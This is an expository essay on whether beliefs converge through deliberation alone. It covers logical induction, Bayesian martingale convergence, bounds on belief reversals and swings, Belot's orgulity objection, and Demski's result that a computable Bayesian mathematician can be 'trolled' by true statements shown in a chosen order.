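# Do debates converge as deliberation time grows, and what would false convergence look like in a static world?

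## What does it mean for a belief to settle when the world stands still?

People can change their minds because they observe something new or because they think further about the information they already have. Learning from observation has a well-developed theory, built around Bayes' theorem. Change of mind through thought alone is harder to describe, and it raises the question of whether someone's opinion on a yes/no question would ever settle if they could think for as long as they liked without observing anything new.

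Suppose a mathematician works alone on Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. After an hour, she has checked a few dozen cases by hand and gives the conjecture a probability of 0.8. After a year, she has noticed that larger even numbers tend to split into two primes in more ways, and she raises her probability to 0.97. If she could work for a century, she might have a proof, a counterexample, a doubt about her own earlier argument, or nothing. Her numbers are invented, but *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematics, uses a similar one as an illustration, a price of 98 cents for a share that pays a dollar if the conjecture is true. Throughout, her probability changes while the truth of the conjecture stays fixed.

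Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the two sources of doubt using a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the program may still not know the output, either because an unseen coin toss decided the input or because they have not had time to work out what the program does. No amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed, but enough thinking will remove the doubt about the program.

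In a *static world*, the answer is fixed and no new observations arrive, so belief changes only through thinking or argument. Mathematics is the clearest example, but a jury deliberating after hearing all the evidence is also in a static world. A *consideration* is anything relevant to the question that thinking or debate brings to light, such as an argument, a proof, a calculation, or a new hypothesis. A reasoner's *belief trajectory* is the sequence of probabilities p(t) that they give to "yes" after deliberating for time t. For the mathematician, p(one hour) = 0.8 and p(one year) = 0.97.

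*Convergence* then has its ordinary mathematical meaning. The trajectory converges to a value L, written

lim p(t) = L as t → ∞,

when for every margin ε > 0 there is a time T such that |p(t) − L| < ε for all t > T. In words: name any margin, however small, and there is a time after which the belief stays within that margin of L. The important word is "stays". A belief that reaches 0.9 and wanders off again has not converged to 0.9, however often it comes back. Nor does the belief have to approach L steadily; it may lurch about for a thousand years first.

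A belief stated as a probability stays between 0 and 1, so it can't drift off to infinity. It can fail to converge only if there are two levels, say 0.4 and 0.6, such that it falls below the lower one and rises above the upper one infinitely often.

### Five questions that sound like one

Asking whether deliberation converges could mean asking any of five questions, and answering one often leaves the others unanswered.

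People who ask whether a debate converges may want to know only whether the belief settles, whatever the value. This is a weak requirement, because a person who answers 0.5 to every question and never reconsiders meets it perfectly.

A belief settles on the truth if its limit is 1 when the answer is "yes" and 0 when the answer is "no". A belief that settles at 0.7 when the answer is "yes" favors the correct answer but does not settle on the truth.

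The question may instead be whether several people settle on the same value. Agreement compares different people's beliefs at one time, whereas convergence compares one person's belief with what that person believes later. Two debaters can converge without agreeing if one settles at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. A whole room can also agree this evening on a view that everyone in it will have dropped in ten years, though their agreement could easily be mistaken for evidence of convergence.

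The definition of a limit requires that a time T exist but sets no upper bound on it, so a belief can converge too slowly to be useful. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner with this problem. It starts by giving probability 0 to every mathematical statement, works through all possible proofs one after another, and changes a statement's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. It eventually reaches the truth on every statement that is provable or refutable. But its probabilities are no help in judging statements it hasn't yet proved, because it gives a theorem with a long proof the same 0 that it gives to 1 + 1 = 3.

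Finally, a reasoner may not be able to tell whether its belief has settled, though people often act as if they could. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) noticed this habit in applied mathematics, where someone computing the terms of a convergent sequence assumes that the latest term is close to the limit because the last three terms are close to each other. This usually works, but it fails for the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + .... The hundredth term changes the total by only 0.0001, while the total is still about 0.01 short of its limit. Someone who took the size of the last step as their remaining error would underestimate it by a factor of about a hundred. The error is even harder to judge in a debate, because the steps do not all go in the same direction as they do in this sum.

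### Four trajectories

The table gives four invented trajectories. In every row the true answer is "yes".

| Thinking time | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | Ever after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on the truth | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 | approaches 1 |
| Settles on a wrong limit | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | stays at 0.10 |
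| Swings forever | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.30 | keeps crossing 0.5 by a wide margin |
| Long plateau, then reversal | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.96 | approaches 1 |

The reasoner who settles on the truth has a setback in the first month but still converges. The one whose belief swings forever might be someone who eventually hears an equally good rebuttal to each good argument, and a reply to each rebuttal.

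The wrong limit and the plateau match to the last digit for the first hundred years. They differ only in the thousand-year column, which someone in year 100 doesn't have.

A *wrong limit* is a value that favours the false answer and where the trajectory settles for good. *False convergence* is a long stable stretch of the trajectory that looks like the limit but that the reasoner later leaves. Enough extra thinking time exposes false convergence, but it can't correct a wrong limit, because by definition the belief never moves away from it. An outside observation or a different starting point might help with a wrong limit.

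False convergence can happen without any mistake about the question. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute the digits after the first few. They imagine a reasoner who assigns 10% to "this digit is a 7", stays there for a very long time, and finally moves to 0 or 1 when the calculation comes in. This fits the definition because the probability stays flat for a long time at a value that is not its limit. Yet 10% was reasonable until the calculation came in, since about one digit in ten is a 7 and the reasoner couldn't tell which. It would have been a mistake to conclude from the steady probability that there was nothing more to find out.

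The definition also doesn't specify what counts as "long" or "stable", so anyone counting cases has to choose thresholds, such as "within 0.05 for at least ten years". The choice matters a good deal because the plateau in the table lasts most of a century, which looks like a settled opinion to the people living through it but like an early phase to someone looking back from the year 10,000.

### Prior, posterior and odds

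Most of the theory of how beliefs change starts from Bayes' theorem, a formula for conditional probabilities (the probability of one thing, supposing another). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the theorem's central insight is that data support a hypothesis when the hypothesis, if true, would make the data probable.

The probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before taking in a piece of evidence is their *prior*; the probability afterwards is their *posterior*. The arithmetic is easiest in *odds*, the probability for divided by the probability against. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o), so that 0.5 is odds of 1 and 0.8 is odds of 4. Good, who writes "initial" and "final" where later authors write "prior" and "posterior", gives the rule for a hypothesis H and evidence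 E in this form:

posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false).

The evidence multiplies the odds by the fraction on the right. Good calls this fraction the "factor", a name Alan Turing suggested to him in conversation in 1940.

In another invented example, a factory manager thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a machine is misaligned. A misaligned machine produces a faulty part 60% of the time, and an aligned one 10% of the time. She picks up one part and it is faulty. Her prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the factor is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so her posterior odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 0.6. These become her prior odds for the next part. If that part is also faulty, and faults occur independently given the state of the machine, she multiplies her odds by 6 again and gets 9, a probability of 0.9.

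Once the machine stops, no more parts arrive, so she has no new evidence to update on. If she is a perfect Bayesian, her belief stays at 0.9 no matter how much time passes.

### Why a perfect reasoner has nothing to deliberate about

That flat line follows from the theory's assumption of *logical omniscience*, which means that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of what they believe. Ordinary probability theory builds this in by requiring B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, even if no one has noticed the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

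Good had made the same complaint in 1950 about his own axioms. They require the probability that the millionth digit of π is a 7 to be exactly 1 or 0, but someone who had to bet without doing the calculation would naturally say about 1/10. He thought the problem mattered in practice, since chess players and applied mathematicians constantly rely on things they haven't proved but think very likely. The statistician L. J. Savage returned to it in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). To comply with the theory, a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. It seems odd to call someone irrational for declining to do that.

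In a static world, an omniscient reasoner's belief never changes, because they have already drawn every conclusion, weighed every argument and thought of every hypothesis. Their trajectory is flat from the start, at 0 or 1 on a mathematical question that the axioms decide, and at some value in between, set by the evidence, on a factual question with a fixed body of evidence. Such a reasoner therefore always converges and can never show false convergence. Their limit can still be wrong, so a wrong limit doesn't by itself prove that somebody reasoned badly. For example, if the evidence against an innocent defendant happens to be strong, a flawless juror will stay at 0.9 for "guilty".

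Deliberation changes beliefs in interesting ways only for reasoners who fall short of the ideal, as everyone does. Good also saw that this applies to ordinary learning from experience. He wrote that a person could, in principle, work out in advance what to believe given every possible observation. In practice that would take too long, and people don't consider what an observation would mean until they have made it, so much of what looks like learning from the world is delayed deliberation.

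Good proposed a modest change to the theory to make room for such people. He weakened one axiom so that two equivalent statements must have the same probability only once "you have seen" that they are equivalent. A person may then give a particular value of the millionth digit a probability of 1/10 until they do the calculation, after which they have to move to 0 or 1. When someone discovers a contradiction among their beliefs, Good's revised verdict is that the beliefs are "now" unreasonable, rather than simply unreasonable, which brings time into the theory. The philosopher Ian Hacking similarly argued in 1967 that a person has to be certain of a logical truth only when they know that it is one.

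This allows a belief to change through thought alone and fixes where it must go once the proof is found, but it gives very little guidance for the years before that. False convergence happens in those years, so a theory of deliberation has to cover them. Garrabrant and colleagues criticize all such proposals for leaving open what probability a statement should have while its links to other statements are suspected but not yet proven. Their answer is the logical inductor, a reasoner whose probabilities, read as market prices, no efficient trading strategy can exploit without bound. An older shortcut keeps the perfect Bayesian and treats each consideration as an observation with its own factor, like a faulty part off the machine. On that model, the belief moves during deliberation as a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value.

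## Does an ideal Bayesian's belief settle, and how much can it swing on the way?

An otherwise ideal Bayesian who treats considerations as observations can't know what her own thinking will turn up, but she assigns a probability in advance to everything it might. The mathematics of learning from observations then applies even though the world is static. It implies that her belief settles with probability one and that large swings on the way are rare. But "probability one" and "rare" both refer to probabilities under her own prior.

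### Why the belief is a martingale

Take again the mathematician who gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 0.8. She plans to spend a week looking for a flaw in the informal argument that persuaded her. She thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that she will find one, and that finding one would bring her down to 0.5. (These numbers are invented too.) They already determine what she has to believe if the search comes up empty. It must be 0.9, because

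1/4 × 0.5 + 3/4 × 0.9 = 0.8.

In general, let c stand for anything that next week might bring, including nothing new. Then

p(now) = the sum, over every c, of P(c) × P(yes, given c).

The equation only divides the probability of "yes" among the ways the week could go. Since P(yes, given c) is what she will believe if c turns up, the right-hand side is her expected belief next week. This equals her belief today, so the trajectory is a martingale.

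The mathematician can still predict which way her belief is likely to move. She has a three in four chance of being more confident next week, by 0.1, and a one in four chance of being less confident, by 0.3, so her expected change is zero. If she expected to end the week at 0.85 on average, she would already have grounds for believing 0.85 and should move there today.

This model requires her to have a probability for each consideration before it comes up, and nobody has one for a really new idea. The sum leaves out any argument she had never imagined, so the equation doesn't limit how far her belief can move when one arrives.

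### Buying low and selling high

Joseph Doob's classic proof that such a belief must converge is essentially an argument about gambling. *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (Leike and Hutter, 2018) goes through several versions of it.

A hypothetical share pays a dollar if the answer is "yes", and its price always equals the reasoner's current belief in "yes". A gambler buys one share when the price is 40 cents or less, sells it when the price is 60 cents or more, and repeats. Each completed round earns her at least 20 cents. If the belief swung between these two levels forever, she would make unlimited money.

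The price is a martingale, however, so this is a fair game. Whatever rule the gambler follows, her expected gain by any given date is zero, as long as she can't see the future. Her possible losses are small as well. The only share she can lose money on is one that she still holds on that date, and she paid at most 40 cents for it. If U is the number of rounds she has completed, then

0 = expected gain ≥ 0.20 × E(U) − 0.40,

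so E(U), the expected number of rounds, is at most 2. For any two levels a and b, with a below b, the same reasoning gives a cap of a/(b − a).

On average the belief rises from 0.4 to 0.6 at most twice, however long the gambler waits. If there were any positive chance of infinitely many crossings, the average would be infinite, so that chance must be zero. The same is true for 0.41 and 0.42, or any other pair of fractions. All these pairs can be written in a single endless list, and in standard probability theory, if every event in such a list has probability zero, the probability that any of them happens is also zero. So with probability one, the belief doesn't cross any pair infinitely often. A probability that never settles to a limit must cross some pair infinitely often, so the belief converges with probability one.

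### Where it settles

The limit is the probability of "yes" given everything that would ever come to light, a result known as Lévy's zero-one law. If all those considerations together settle the question, the limit is 1 when the answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no", again with probability one.

A stream can settle a question even though no single item in it does. Suppose that the mathematician gives up on proofs and checks even numbers one at a time, forever. After n cases without a counterexample, Bayes' theorem puts her belief at

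0.8 / P(the first n cases all pass).

The denominator starts at 1 and falls towards 0.8 as n grows, because every case will pass only if the conjecture is true. So if it is true, her belief climbs towards 1, although she never has a proof. If it is false, she eventually finds the counterexample and her belief drops to 0. By then, her belief might have been above 0.99 for a billion years, even though she reasoned correctly throughout.

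When the evidence leaves the question open, the belief settles somewhere between 0 and 1. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013), a paper on the limits of Bayesian convergence, gives a simple example. Someone watches endless tosses of a coin and wants to know whether it favours heads or tails by two to one, and also whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but carry no information about which coin it is, so her belief about that stays where her prior put it. Jurors are often in this position, because discussion can't supply missing testimony.

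A belief that settles strictly between 0 and 1 can also be wrong, and the reasoner can say in advance how often she expects this to happen. Among the trajectories that settle at 0.1, she expects the answer to be "yes" in a tenth of cases. But she assigns zero probability to settling at 0 on a question whose answer is "yes".

### How likely is a reversal?

Convergence in the limit is little help to somebody who has held an opinion for thirty years and wonders whether it will last. The computer scientist Ernest Davis derives something more useful in a few lines. Davis (2013), in *Bounding changes in probability over time*, considers a reasoner whose belief is now p and asks how likely it is to fall, at any later time, to q or below. Call that event F. If F happens, "no" will at that point have a probability of at least 1 − q. So the probability that F happens and the answer is "no" is at least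 (1 − q) × P(F). This can't be more than the probability of "no" as a whole, which is 1 − p today. Therefore

P(F) ≤ (1 − p)/(1 − q).

From 0.99, the chance of ever falling to 0.5 is at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%. The table gives the caps for some other cases.

| Belief now | Ever falls to 0.5 | Ever falls to 0.2 | Ever falls to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 25% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 12.5% | 10.5% |
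| 0.99 | 2% | 1.25% | 1.05% |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 0.125% | 0.105% |

In each row, the cap on the chance of a near-total collapse is still about half the cap for a fall to even odds, because someone who has dropped from 0.99 to 0.5 is by then quite likely to drop the rest of the way. The formula gives the tightest possible cap. For example, a reasoner at 0.99 meets it exactly if she awaits a single report that will take her either to 1 (with a chance of 98%) or to 0.5 (with a chance of 2%).

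By the same argument, the chance that a belief ever rises from p to q or above is at most p/q. The invented reasoner with a long plateau held a belief at 0.10 for most of a century and then moved to 0.96. An ideal Bayesian at 0.10 would give at most a 10.4% chance of ever reaching 0.96. False convergence of this kind is uncommon but not extremely rare.

The cap is 10.4% whether a belief has been at 0.10 for ninety years or reached it today. A long plateau might mean that there are no considerations left to find, in which case the real chance of a reversal is well below the cap. But the plateau is not further evidence for "no", because an ideal reasoner has already taken it into account in arriving at 0.10.

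Outsiders can also use the formula to check people who claim to be sure. If a reasoner holds a thousand claims at 0.99, she should expect at most twenty ever to fall to even odds. If a hundred do, she was probably overconfident.

### How many swings?

A belief can fall a long way and recover repeatedly. Davis gives the example of a person who wanders at random along a line with barriers at 0 and 50 and wonders whether she will reach 0 first. The probability that she will is 0.98 when she stands at 1 and 0.02 when she stands at 49. If she happened to drift back and forth between these points all day, her belief should swing between near-certainty and near-disbelief all day too.

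She is very unlikely to have such a day. Her chance of getting from 1 to 49 without touching 0 is 1 in 49, exactly what the reversal formula allows (0.02/0.98). Her chance of then getting back to 1 without touching 50 is also 1 in 49, so the chance of a single round trip is about 1 in 2,400.

The same multiplication works for any two fixed levels. To go from 0.25 up to 0.75 has a chance of at most 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. To come back down has a chance of at most 1/3 as well, so the round trip has at most 1/9. If the levels are a distance a apart, the round trip is likeliest when they lie evenly on either side of 0.5, and the chance of making it k times is at most

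((1 − a)/(1 + a))^(2k).

With a = 0.5, the chance is 1/9 for one round trip, 1/81 for two and 1/729 for three. Swings of the same width are rarer near certainty. One round trip between 0.45 and 0.95 has a chance of about 4%.

The levels have to stay fixed. If a swing can start from any belief and go in either direction, the formula can underestimate the chance. Suppose a belief starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chance, then either returns to 0.5 or continues to 0 or 1, also with equal chance. The chance of two moves of 0.25 in opposite directions is 0.5, but the formula with a = 0.25 gives at most 0.36.

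Leike and Hutter bound the average number of these looser swings. They count an alternation each time the belief has moved by at least a in the direction opposite to the last such move, and show that the expected number is at most 1/a. Over an endless deliberation, that allows an average of at most four alternations of 0.25, or ten of 0.1. Their count can be a little low, because they measure each move from the point where the last one was complete. If a belief rises from 0.5 to 0.6, continues to 0.9 and then falls to 0.8, they count one alternation of 0.1 where most people would probably see two. Measuring from the latest high or low could give an average above 1/a.

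As a shrinks, the cap grows without limit. A belief can therefore go on trembling forever, by smaller and smaller amounts, and still converge.

### A budget for changing one's mind

All of these caps concern large moves. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures every move, large or small. It defines a belief's movement as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty at probability p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

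The proof takes one line of algebra. If the belief goes from p to p′, then

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

For a martingale, the expected value of p − p′ is zero whatever p is, so the right-hand side is zero on average and the two quantities on the left must be equal on average.

Their example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. Her belief starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, with movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to either 0 or 1, with movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4.

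A reasoner's starting belief thus limits how large the sum of her squared changes in belief can be, on average, over all the thinking she will ever do. The limit is never more than 1/4, and for a starting belief of 0.99 it is 0.0099. A single drop from 0.99 to 0.5 adds 0.24 to the sum, about twenty-four times that limit, so such drops must be rare.

A belief that starts at 0.5 and keeps swinging soon moves more than an ideal Bayesian's is likely to. By year 1,000, the invented reasoner whose belief swings forever has a movement of about 1.35. An ideal Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has an average movement of at most 0.25, and so would reach 1.35 less than one time in five. Three more swings of half a point would take the total past 2.07, which Augenblick and Rabin show an ideal Bayesian has at most a 5% chance of reaching. Their simulations suggest that the true 5% mark is nearer 1.31, which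 the reasoner has already passed.

They also tried the test on real forecasts. More than three thousand people had given running probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and on average their beliefs moved 20% more than their gain in certainty could justify. Forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, came close to the ideal for sporting events once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. News kept arriving in these cases, so they aren't evidence about static worlds. Still, if people's beliefs move too much when they have news to react to, it would be surprising if they moved the right amount when people had only arguments.

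Too little movement can also be a bad sign. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, a person with a strong enough bias toward what she already believes changes her beliefs less than a Bayesian would and ends up too sure. To an observer, her beliefs seem to converge calmly. But one sequence of small changes doesn't prove she is biased, because a Bayesian's beliefs may also happen to move little.

None of this holds for estimates of a quantity. A swing from 0.01 to 0.99 is large for a probability because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If the estimate is of how much something will be worth, and the answer could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, repeated swings between 0.01 and 0.99 are small and don't indicate a problem.

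### When only the front runner counts

Most people use the hypothesis that seems best until another does better, rather than assigning a probability to every hypothesis. The minimum description length principle is a formal version of this habit that favors simple hypotheses that fit the data well. Someone following it picks the hypothesis with the smallest total when its own length is added to the length of the data encoded with its help.

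Leike and Hutter show that a reasoner who works this way may keep switching forever, even when there are only two hypotheses and one of them is true. If the true hypothesis P and its rival Q have equal length, the reasoner's preference depends on R, the probability that Q gives to the data so far divided by the probability that P gives to it. The reasoner prefers Q when R is above 1 and P when R is below 1. Because P is true, R is itself a martingale. It has no upper limit, but it can't fall below zero.

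They build Q so that R keeps crossing 1 in narrower and narrower swings. It might go from 0.9 to 1.1 and back, then between 0.95 and 1.05, then between 0.975 and 1.025. (These widths are invented but satisfy the paper's conditions.) Each upward crossing has a small risk of failing, in which case R sinks to zero and the rival never leads again. That risk is at most twice the swing's distance from 1, so it is at most 0.2 for the first swing, 0.1 for the second and 0.05 for the third. The risks add up to at most 0.4, so the front runner keeps changing forever with a probability of at least 0.6. Making the first swing narrow enough brings that probability as close to 1 as desired.

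A full Bayesian who starts with equal odds on P and Q changes her belief only slightly. Her belief in P is 1/(1 + R), which goes from about 0.53 to 0.48, then from 0.51 to 0.49, and settles at 0.5. Her probabilities converge even though the lead keeps switching between P and Q. The debate has reached a stable tie, but someone who recorded only which side was ahead at the end of each round could conclude that it was not converging.

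### Whose probability is it?

All of these results describe what the reasoner expects under her own prior. They are much less informative about whether an outside observer should expect her to succeed. For example, someone who starts out certain that a coin comes up heads a third of the time will stay certain however it lands. Her belief converges, and she gives probability zero to its being wrong. If the coin is fair, her belief has converged to the wrong value, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

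In simple problems, only such dogmatism causes trouble. The statistician David Freedman showed in 1963 that if a repeatable process has finitely many possible outcomes, a prior that puts some probability near every hypothesis about their chances will lead to the truth whichever hypothesis is true, except on runs of outcomes to which the true hypothesis gives probability zero. Belot points out that this fails when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For typical hypotheses, typical priors then lead nowhere near the truth. And a reasoner whose hypotheses are all false cannot settle on a true one.

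The most debated case concerns a sequence of 0s and 1s, revealed one digit at a time, and whether it represents a rational number, meaning that it ends in a block that repeats forever. This question could easily arise in a static world, for instance when someone computes the digits of a constant one after another and wants to know whether it is rational. *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson 2015), a reply to Belot, uses the closely related question of whether the sequence is periodic. In it, a reasoner succeeds if her probability that the sequence is periodic eventually gets to the correct side of 1/2 and stays there. She is open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some continuation would take that probability below 1/2 and another would take it above. She should come to think the sequence periodic after a long repetitive stretch, and doubt it after a long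 stretch of noise.

An open-minded reasoner's belief can be kept from settling. Suppose two players take turns extending the sequence of digits she sees, each adding as many as they like. One wants her to succeed, and the other, the spoiler, wants her to fail. The spoiler can always win by adding enough digits on each turn to push her probability above 1/2 and then below it. Mathematicians call a set of sequences *meagre* if a spoiler can always keep the resulting sequence out of it in such a game, and they usually think of meagre sets as negligibly small. By this standard, the set of sequences on which she succeeds is negligible, even though she starts out assigning probability one to her success.

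Belot takes this as an objection to Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because Bayesianism requires people to be certain they will succeed at a task designed so that failure is typical. He calls this certainty "orgulity", an old word for pride.

The philosopher Simon Huttegger answers in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) that the worry largely goes away if we consider large but finite numbers of observations. At any finite stage, the Bayesian isn't certain of being right. The theorem implies that, for any margin and any probability below 1, there is some finite number of observations after which she expects to be within that margin of her limit with that probability. According to *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Savage's own convergence result of 1954 was of this cautious kind and needed weaker assumptions than the later, stronger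 versions. Huttegger's answer seems right as far as it goes, and nobody will ever make infinitely many observations. But the Bayesian is still sure that she will converge to the truth in the end, which is what Belot found objectionable.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a rational set of probabilities. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), Huttegger notes that it fails for reasoners who reject countable additivity and for those with imprecise probabilities. Doob's proof uses countable additivity to treat an endless list of zero-probability events as having probability zero together. Without that rule, the mathematician who checks even numbers could give probability 0.2 to there being a counterexample somewhere, but probability zero to there being one below any number she can name. She would already expect every case she checked to pass, so her confidence in the conjecture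 would stay at 0.8 forever, even if it were true.

Adam Elga used priors that violate countable additivity to show that a Bayesian can be modest about her prospects of reaching the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020), which takes up his argument, describes a drawback of this modesty. A reasoner's probabilities can approach certainty in a false hypothesis, and she can't distinguish this from becoming certain of a true one. A reasoner who obeys countable additivity gives such an outcome probability zero. Whether a prior should allow for this outcome depends on whether one wants an honest forecast or a guarantee of reaching the truth.

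Weatherson keeps countable additivity but replaces the single prior with a set of priors, each of which the reasoner updates. In one of his examples, every prior in the set gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to periodic sequences, but the priors differ in how they spread that second half. Suppose every digit is 0. A prior whose periodic half gives this sequence a chance of one in a thousand will favour "periodic" after ten zeros at the latest, since a fair coin produces ten in a row less than one time in a thousand. A prior that gives it one in a million may need twenty. Every prior eventually favours "periodic", but however many zeros have appeared, the set still contains priors that have hardly moved, so the reasoner as a whole never favours it.

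She has avoided arrogance, but she never learns anything about periodicity, however strong the evidence. Weatherson sees this, so he requires that, for each answer, some possible evidence could make the reasoner confident of it. He argues that Belot's objection doesn't apply straightforwardly to imprecise Bayesians. But his example is still awkward for anyone hoping that deliberation converges, because each of her priors settles on the truth while the disagreement among them never ends.

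There is also some reason to doubt that meagreness is the right guide to what to expect. The sequences in which the share of heads settles at one half also form a meagre set, because a spoiler can always add enough heads to push the share above 0.9 and then enough tails to push it below 0.1. Yet we still expect a fair coin's share of heads to settle at one half. Belot uses meagreness because spaces of hypotheses usually have no natural probability measure, and he acknowledges that the two notions of size sometimes conflict. The spoiler succeeds by choosing each new stretch of the sequence after seeing the reasoner's current belief, which an opponent in a debate can do but a coin or the digits of a constant cannot.

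## Can true statements, shown in a chosen order, keep a belief swinging forever?

The spoiler in Belot's argument wins by choosing which digits come next. Nobody can choose which mathematical statements are true, but a teacher, an opponent or the reasoner's own habits can determine which true statements she sees first. The researcher Abram Demski calls a reasoner *trollable* if someone can drive her belief up and down forever by showing her only true statements in a chosen order. He reports in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) that every Bayesian of one natural but limited kind is trollable.

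### A mathematician with ordinary limits

In this result, a mathematician assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic and updates by Bayes' theorem whenever someone proves a sentence to her. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which everyone here assumes to be consistent. A sentence is a theorem if the axioms prove it, refutable if they prove its negation, and undecidable if they do neither. Her prior must meet three conditions.

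It must be computable, meaning a program can calculate her probability for any sentence. For simplicity, suppose the program gives exact fractions.

Her probabilities must also be propositionally coherent, which means they obey the usual rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". If she is sure of A and of "A implies B", she is sure of B. But she treats a sentence about all numbers as a single unit. Until someone proves it to her, she may not notice that "every x equals itself" and "every y equals itself" mean the same thing.

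A computable reasoner can't do much better than this standard, though it may seem low. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that if a prior gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, no formula of arithmetic can define it, so no program can compute it. The paper also shows that if the prior only has to respect what is provable, a formula can define it, but a program still can't compute it.

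The last condition is that she gives no theorem probability zero. Without it, someone could prove to her a statement she had ruled out, and she couldn't use Bayes' theorem to work out what to believe next.

### How to halve her odds

Let x be any sentence to which she gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A proof due mainly to Scott Garrabrant shows that a troll can push this probability down. It starts by finding a theorem t that she would doubt if she knew x to be true, meaning that P(t given x) is at most 1/2.

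Suppose there were no such theorem. Then, given x, she would assign every theorem more than 1/2. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so she would assign every refutable sentence less than 1/2. A program could then calculate her probabilities and sort all sentences into two piles, with every theorem in the "yes" pile and every refutable sentence in the "no" pile. (It wouldn't matter where the undecidable ones went.)

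But no program can do this. For any sorting program, Gödel's technique for making sentences refer to themselves gives a sentence g that amounts to "the program puts g in the 'no' pile". If the program does put g there, a proof in Peano arithmetic can trace the program's steps and establish g, so the "no" pile contains a theorem. If it puts g in the "yes" pile, the same kind of proof refutes g, so the "yes" pile contains a refutable sentence.

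So a suitable t exists, and the troll can find it by listing theorems and calculating her probability for each. He then proves to her that x implies t. This is a theorem as well, because a proof of t is enough to show that anything implies t. The implication is false only if x is true and t is false, so learning it removes that one case and leaves the others alone:

new odds of x = P(x and t) / P(not x) ≤ 1/2 × P(x) / P(not x).

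If she starts with a probability of 0.8, her odds are 4 to 1. One such step at least halves them, to 2 to 1 or lower, which is a probability of at most 0.67. The troll can repeat this with a new t each time, since her updated beliefs still meet all three conditions. After ten steps her odds are at most 4 to 1,024, so her probability is at most about 0.004.

The mathematician reacts sensibly to each step. When she learns that x has a consequence she finds doubtful, she becomes less sure of x, not knowing that the consequence is true. Similarly, the axiom of choice, a standard assumption about infinite collections, implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size as the original. Someone who finds this incredible may reasonably become less sure of the axiom.

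An invented example shows what the troll is holding back. The troll's target gives x a probability of 0.8 and t a probability of 0.5, and thinks the two are independent.

| | At first | After learning "x implies t" | After also learning t |
|---|---|---|---|
| x true, t true | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| x true, t false | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| x false, t true | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| x false, t false | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |
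| Her belief in x | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

A proof of t would return her belief to where it started. For the trick to work, the troll has to show her the implication before the proof and have another implication ready by the time she learns t.

### Up again, and so on forever

To raise her belief in x, the troll does the same to "not x". He finds a theorem t that she doubts assuming x is false, and proves to her that "not x" implies t. This at least halves her odds of "not x", so it at least doubles her odds of x. If the downward steps left her odds of x at 1 to 256, ten upward steps bring them back to at least 4 to 1.

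A slightly simplified version of Demski's construction makes the swings continue forever. The troll has a list of all sentences and works in rounds. In round n, he takes the first n sentences on the list that she still gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1. He pushes her probability for each one below 1/n and then above 1 − 1/n. Before the next round, he proves the next theorem from a complete list of theorems, so she eventually sees every theorem proved.

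A sentence drops out if her probability for it ever reaches exactly 0 or 1. Some sentences must stay in. If they all dropped out, a program could simulate the exchange and sort the sentences by whether they ended at 1 or 0. No theorem could end at 0 and no refutable sentence at 1, so the program would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. The sentences that stay in swing between almost 0 and almost 1 forever. They must be undecidable, because she eventually sees a proof or refutation of every other sentence.

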